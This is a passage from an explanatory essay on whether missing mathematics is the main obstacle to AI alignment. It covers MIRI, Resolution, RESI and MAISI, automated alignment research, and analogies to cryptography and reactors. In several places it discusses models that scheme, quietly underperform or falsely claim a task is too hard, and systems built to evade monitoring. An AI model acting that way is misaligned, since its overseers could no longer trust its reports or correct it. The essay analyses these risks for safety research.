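For some questions, the proof is still the hard part, such as finding the threshold at which two bounded FairBots cooperate or what a network with two hidden units learns in the coin problem. Levine points to MAIS, a larger repository of open problems for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Claude and GPT drafted more than 100 pages of its problems, so AI is already helping to choose the questions. Mario Brčić maintains a companion collection, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which contains machine-checked proofs of results relevant to safety, as well as verdicts on proposed solutions to MAIS problems.

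AI has so far helped to settle some results that bear on alignment, such as the one on bounded FairBot and its mirror image and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. None of these results comes close to showing that a large trained network is safe. Developers may have aimed their systems at famous problems first, so the contrast with the Riemann hypothesis does not establish that alignment lacks only good definitions.

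### Research that AI can check and research that it cannot

AI systems could also take over parts of alignment research other than proofs. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automating this research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, where experts can reasonably disagree. The hardest tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

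| Task | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Prove or refute an exact conjecture | Run a proof checker |
| Improve a model's score on a test of deception | Run the test, and another that the researcher has not seen |
| Decide whether the test measures deception | Expert judgement |
| Choose a definition of harm | Expert judgement, helped by theorems about its consequences |
| Estimate from all the evidence how likely a new model is to be safe | Expert judgement, with no safe way to find out by trial and error |

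The best evidence for automation comes from the second row. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten problems, such as deception or flattery, in small language models. The agents proposed training methods, and a separate program scored the results. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had not seen. It beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. The agents had an advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. The results still show that AI can do useful alignment work for about $4 an hour when success can be measured well.

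The accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) similarly argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science and that much empirical alignment research resembles it, but that other kinds of alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate.

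In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on this is too risky when the mistake is a decision to release a dangerous system. They also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. For example, an agent writing a test might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

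Their other main concern is evidence that shares a hidden weakness. Suppose a new model is as likely as not to be scheming, and each of ten papers would double the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then

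0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%, some fifty times higher. Existing methods of oversight do not solve this problem. Debate, for instance, has no satisfactory way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another.

Even if an AI system proved a hundred theorems about a definition of harm, each with a correct Lean proof, none of them would protect anyone from a kind of harm that the definition omits.

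## Whether missing mathematics is the main obstacle

AI that proves theorems cheaply would help most if missing mathematics were the main thing preventing developers from building safe systems. Several organisations believe that it is, or at least that nobody can be confident of safety without more theory. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A failure by a sufficiently capable AI system may be irreversible.
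2. Tests on weaker systems may not show how such a system will behave.
3. Developers who want confidence before they build it must therefore get that confidence from theory.
4. The theory does not exist yet.

### The organisations behind the argument

MIRI was an early advocate of this view. It was founded in 2000 to speed up AI, because its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality. He later decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003 and to the mathematics of agents in 2013. MIRI (2024) still considers humanity's understanding of alignment far too weak for smarter-than-human systems, and thinks most research either misses the core difficulties or assumes them away.

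Resolution, which launched in June 2026, makes a more modest version of the argument. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at UK AISI, and Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution describes most of the AI companies' alignment methods as reactive, meaning that they work but give little insight into when they will fail. It wants reasons to expect that good behaviour in training and tests will continue on long real-world tasks. It hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, then bring real training as close as possible to those assumptions. It does not aim to prove that good behaviour will continue in neural networks themselves.

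Resolution plans to pursue many approaches because it knows of none that is highly likely to succeed. If five approaches each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that some obstacle blocks all five, and that each has an independent 20% chance otherwise. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 34%. Partial successes might also combine. Singular learning theory could show when in training to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for. Debate might supply that aim, but it needs learning theory to show that training can reach a safe equilibrium.

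The funder Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, models its approach on cryptography. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, along with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team. RESI argues that tests can find failures but cannot show that an important class of them is absent. It wants designers to state safety properties in advance and build mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before release.

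Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026, took leave from the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI, and in September announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that MAISI has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full research semester starts in January 2027. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says, "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence". He wants to understand what a network has learned and how it makes decisions, and would be "thrilled" if someone else solved the problem before MAISI opened.

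### Whether a failure would be final

Early aircraft designers learned from failures, a method RESI calls "fly-fix-fly". RESI says that this lasted until engineers could model phenomena such as turbulence well enough to design against them. Suppose each of ten generations of an AI system has a 10% chance of a serious failure. Developers who can repair the damage should expect about one failure, and will learn from it. If the damage from any failure can't be repaired, the chance of getting through all ten generations is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

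Many failures may not be final. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's abilities. They treat alignment as only one of many defences and consider society's resilience the most neglected. If resilience meant that only one failure in ten was final, the chance of getting through ten generations would rise to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

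So far people have recovered from AI failures, including the Hugging Face incident, after which developers added security procedures. But people could still stop those systems, and the argument for theory is about systems that might prevent people from stopping them. Nobody can safely measure what share of such systems' failures would be irreversible. The share needn't be large for the premise to hold, though. If it were one in ten, the chance of an irreversible failure over the ten generations would still be nearly 10%.

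### Whether evidence from weaker systems carries over

Developers' methods may improve along with their systems, because each generation differs only somewhat from the one before and developers can use today's models to test and monitor tomorrow's. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes a similarly optimistic view of recent progress. Some people, including Yudkowsky and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, saw Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a bad sign for safety. They reason that models that can make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research too, before anyone has alignment methods that can cope.

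Snider agrees that superintelligence may be close, but not that the proof makes disaster more likely. Superhuman research ability arrived before a broad ability to act independently in the world, which Snider calls a lucky order for safety. Alignment also seems to have kept up, instead of failing in the "sharp left turn" that some researchers had predicted, in which a system's abilities extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Claude worked hard on the problem that Levent Alpöge gave it, though Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if it had falsely said the problem was too difficult. A system like this might therefore be able to do alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to trust.

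This is evidence against the prediction that good behaviour would collapse as soon as a model surpassed people at research. It is less informative about deception, because Alpöge could check a finished proof with Lean, so Claude had little to gain from a false one, and a model that quietly gave up on some other problem would not have made the news. A commenter on Snider's post suspects that today's methods will fail the first time a superintelligence is strongly motivated to make them fail, and that no more robust methods exist. The commenter admits that this is an intuition, not an argument. If it is right, the companies' methods would fail and the new theory institutes would not find better ones.

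A simple calculation shows how little a run of successes can establish by itself. Suppose each generation turns out safe with the same unknown probability, and every value of that probability is equally likely at first. After n safe generations, the chance that the next one is safe is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten safe generations, the estimated probability that the next will be safe is 11/12, or about 92%, and it reaches 99.9% only after 998. The calculation ignores everything developers learn within a generation, so it is too pessimistic about careful testing. But it also assumes that the next generation will resemble the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute. Higher confidence requires some understanding of why the earlier systems were safe and whether that reason will still apply.

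### Whether confidence has to come from theory

Engineers have often built reliable machines before anyone understood them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of such engines until 1824. One argument from this precedent is that developers should keep building and testing, and theorists can explain the results later. The usual reply is that steam engineers could learn from boilers that exploded, so the argument again depends on whether people could recover from a failure of advanced AI.

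Alex Altair, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, goes further and sees little use for experiments in that work. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) places the field somewhere between mathematics and science. Mathematicians can study any set of axioms, whether or not it describes anything real, while scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. Researchers on agent foundations want to understand something real, but they use almost entirely mathematical methods and are still unsure which mathematical objects to study.

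Altair gives two reasons for doing without experiments. The first is that powerful agents do not exist yet, and creating one to study would be too dangerous. The second is that researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms developers use. They do not understand the consequences of these laws, such as what fraction of capable systems would seek power as a means to their goals.

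Altair finds computability theory the most helpful precedent. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what computers can and cannot do, without needing experiments to resolve the difficulties he met. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done the same, but doubts that Archimedes could have, because a thinker needs some experience that points towards the right concepts. Altair also cites cosmologists, who cannot intervene in the early universe, and nuclear physicists, who got their first reactions and detonations mostly right.

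In a reply to the essay, one commenter objected that this history is selective. People remember the elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger number that did not. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition. The commenter added that researchers can already study imperfect agents, both people and current AI models. If a theory explains nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about the first superintelligence. Experiments can also partly answer how closely a trained model resembles an ideal agent.

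Another commenter, aysja, answered that many basic scientific concepts came from thought experiments and mathematics, including Galileo's relativity, Einstein's account of simultaneity, and information theory. Aysja added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that the value of the few great successes matters more than the number of failures. The first commenter replied that those theories succeeded because scientists later tested their ideas and rejected the ones that failed.

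Nuclear physics supports parts of both positions. In a pile of uranium and graphite, each neutron leads on average to k new ones. While k is below 1, a steady source of neutrons produces a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons for each one it emits. This total is 10 at k = 0.9, 20 at k = 0.95 and 100 at k = 0.99, and at k = 1 the reaction sustains itself. Someone who watched only the total would see it shoot up with little warning. But its reciprocal, 1 − k, falls steadily towards zero, so experimenters who add material a little at a time can predict when the reaction will become self-sustaining. Enrico Fermi's team used a measurement of this kind to start the first reactor safely in Chicago in 1942.

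Fermi needed theory to know what to measure, and measurements to find the value of k. Tests on weak AI systems would be much better evidence about strong ones if someone found a similar quantity for alignment. The local learning coefficient is a candidate, but nobody has shown that it predicts a model's honesty. Nuclear physics also shows that one wrong assumption can make a prediction far too low. In 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react.

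### Whether safety can be defined as exactly as secrecy

RESI points out that early ciphers were repeatedly broken and repaired until cryptographers defined security exactly and built schemes that met the definitions. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave one such definition in 1982. In its usual modern form, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the defender encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if no polynomial-time attacker guesses correctly with probability more than negligibly above one half.

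The definition had the unexpected consequence that a secure public-key encryption scheme must use randomness. Anyone can encrypt a message with such a scheme, so if it always encrypted the same message in the same way, an attacker could encrypt both candidate messages and see which result matches. The definition thus exposed a practical weakness, since a spy who expects either "attack" or "retreat" could use the same trick.

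A similar game for AI safety would need a rule for when the AI system has lost, and nobody has an exact definition of harm. The encryption game doesn't depend on what the messages mean or who would suffer if they leaked. Cryptographers also design their schemes to make proofs possible, whereas training produces networks that nobody designed in detail.

RESI responds that researchers need not settle the definitions first. They may find the right concept only while building a protocol, or learn from an impossibility proof that they should have asked a different question. RESI also does not depend on a single definition of safety. Its initial directions may include verification, delegation, incentives and legal mechanisms, and it plans to study whether separate guarantees still hold when people combine the parts. This seems a sensible way to get exact results about narrow properties, but it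 is less clear that enough of them would add up to safety. Corrigibility and reward hacking already have exact definitions, yet researchers still disagree about whether they capture what matters.

RESI also says that cryptography's inventions have withstood decades of attack. That record has weakened since the American government's warning of 2 December 2026. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a few days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Even if the mathematical problem behind a scheme turns out to be easy, the definition of secrecy remains useful, and engineers can look for another scheme that meets it.

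Developing the mathematics fast enough is a further difficulty. Cryptography gained public-key encryption in 1976, the definition of secrecy in 1982 and zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. Those nine years were quick for a new science, but Resolution thinks superintelligence could arrive in the next few years. RESI's answer to whether its approach is fast enough is that "it has to be". RESI expects AI tools to help, and partial results to improve current systems along the way.

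### Knowledge of the world and of values

Other critics accept that the theory is missing but think it is not the only gap. Dickson objected to guaranteed safety because nobody has adequate models of bodies, minds and societies. More theorems would not supply the data for those models or reveal what people value.

Some of the missing theory may also be philosophy. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post about academics who are leaving for AI companies, says that many open problems in agent foundations are ill-defined or too hard. The commenter's example is how to reason about what would happen if a fixed program did something other than what it does. Somebody has to decide which properties this reasoning should have before a mathematician can look for a theory of it. A working mathematician in the same discussion agreed. As AI takes over more of the proofs, this philosophical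 work will probably account for more of the delay.

### Time, competition and politics

MIRI's own history supports a different diagnosis. Nate Soares said that its engineering-heavy 2017 research programme had "largely failed" by the end of 2020. In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI for a very long time. Some staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. The stated aim of its communications strategy is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024).

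MIRI continued some technical research after this change, but expected too little progress without more time. The change therefore does not show that MIRI came to think the mathematics unimportant. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a note to the announcement, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength. A commenter thought MIRI was giving up too early, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach and new concepts can arrive suddenly, as they did in Einstein's "miracle year". MIRI made its decision before AI systems could prove major theorems. That ability could speed up alignment theory, but could also bring superintelligence closer.

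Suppose, for illustration, that the theory needs 12 years of work at the present pace and superintelligence is four years away. Researchers could finish in time if they worked three times as fast, if governments delayed superintelligence by eight years, or if they worked 1.5 times as fast and governments delayed it by four years. In this example, it makes little sense to ask whether mathematics or time is the main obstacle, because the faster researchers work, the shorter the delay they need.

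Competition makes delay hard to arrange because a company that slows down alone may fall behind, so many people look to governments. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered these events in the same newsletter as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra and concerns that the new model was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

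Even Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than better theoretical foundations, especially in the short term, according to Gowers's *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026).

But a treaty might not remove the need for theory. MIRI wants a halt that lasts until people understand AI far better and can justify confidence in that understanding. It acknowledges that regulators may find it hard to tell when that point has come, and theory could help them. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should instead use the time to enhance human intelligence first, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Theory can also be useful politically. Resolution stays independent of the AI companies partly because it may find only obstacles, and would then want to be free to warn the public loudly.

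### Obstacles to proof and obstacles to safety

Much of the disagreement comes from treating proof and safety as the same goal. It is possible to have either without the other.

| Situation | Can developers prove that a system is safe? | Are people safe from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer uses a complete theory | Yes | Yes, if the specification and world-model are right |
| A complete theory exists but some developers ignore it | Yes, for systems built with it | Not from the other systems |
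| A treaty stops development and there is no theory | No | From more capable systems, while the treaty holds |
| Current methods happen to work for every later system | No | Yes, but nobody could have been sure in advance |

Missing mathematics is the main obstacle to a proof about a large trained network, if "mathematics" includes finding the right definitions. No theorem predicts what goals training will produce, and nobody can state most of the properties the proof should establish. A proof about the network's effects on the world would also need facts that mathematics cannot supply.

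For safety, whether missing mathematics is the main obstacle depends heavily on who uses the theory. Suppose five developers each independently have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Now suppose a new theory cuts the risk to 0.1% for any developer who uses it. If all five use it, the total risk falls to about 0.5%. If one refuses, the total is still about 10%, nearly all of it from that developer. The theory removes most of the danger in both cases, but most of the risk that remains when one developer refuses is a political problem. ARIA faced a similar difficulty when it concluded that openly available AI could bypass its planned gatekeeper.

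People can also have good reasons to work on something other than the main obstacle. *My research agenda in agent foundations* rates slowing AI as a better use of one more person's time than agent foundations, but its author works on theory because of a particular talent for it. Gowers, who advises MAISI, points out that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

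That figure depends on the assumption that their work would reduce the risk. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* argues that mathematics has so far mostly increased it, by helping developers make AI more capable with little regard for controlling it. A theory of how networks learn could do the same, which is one reason Resolution plans to check its results for dangerous uses before publishing them.
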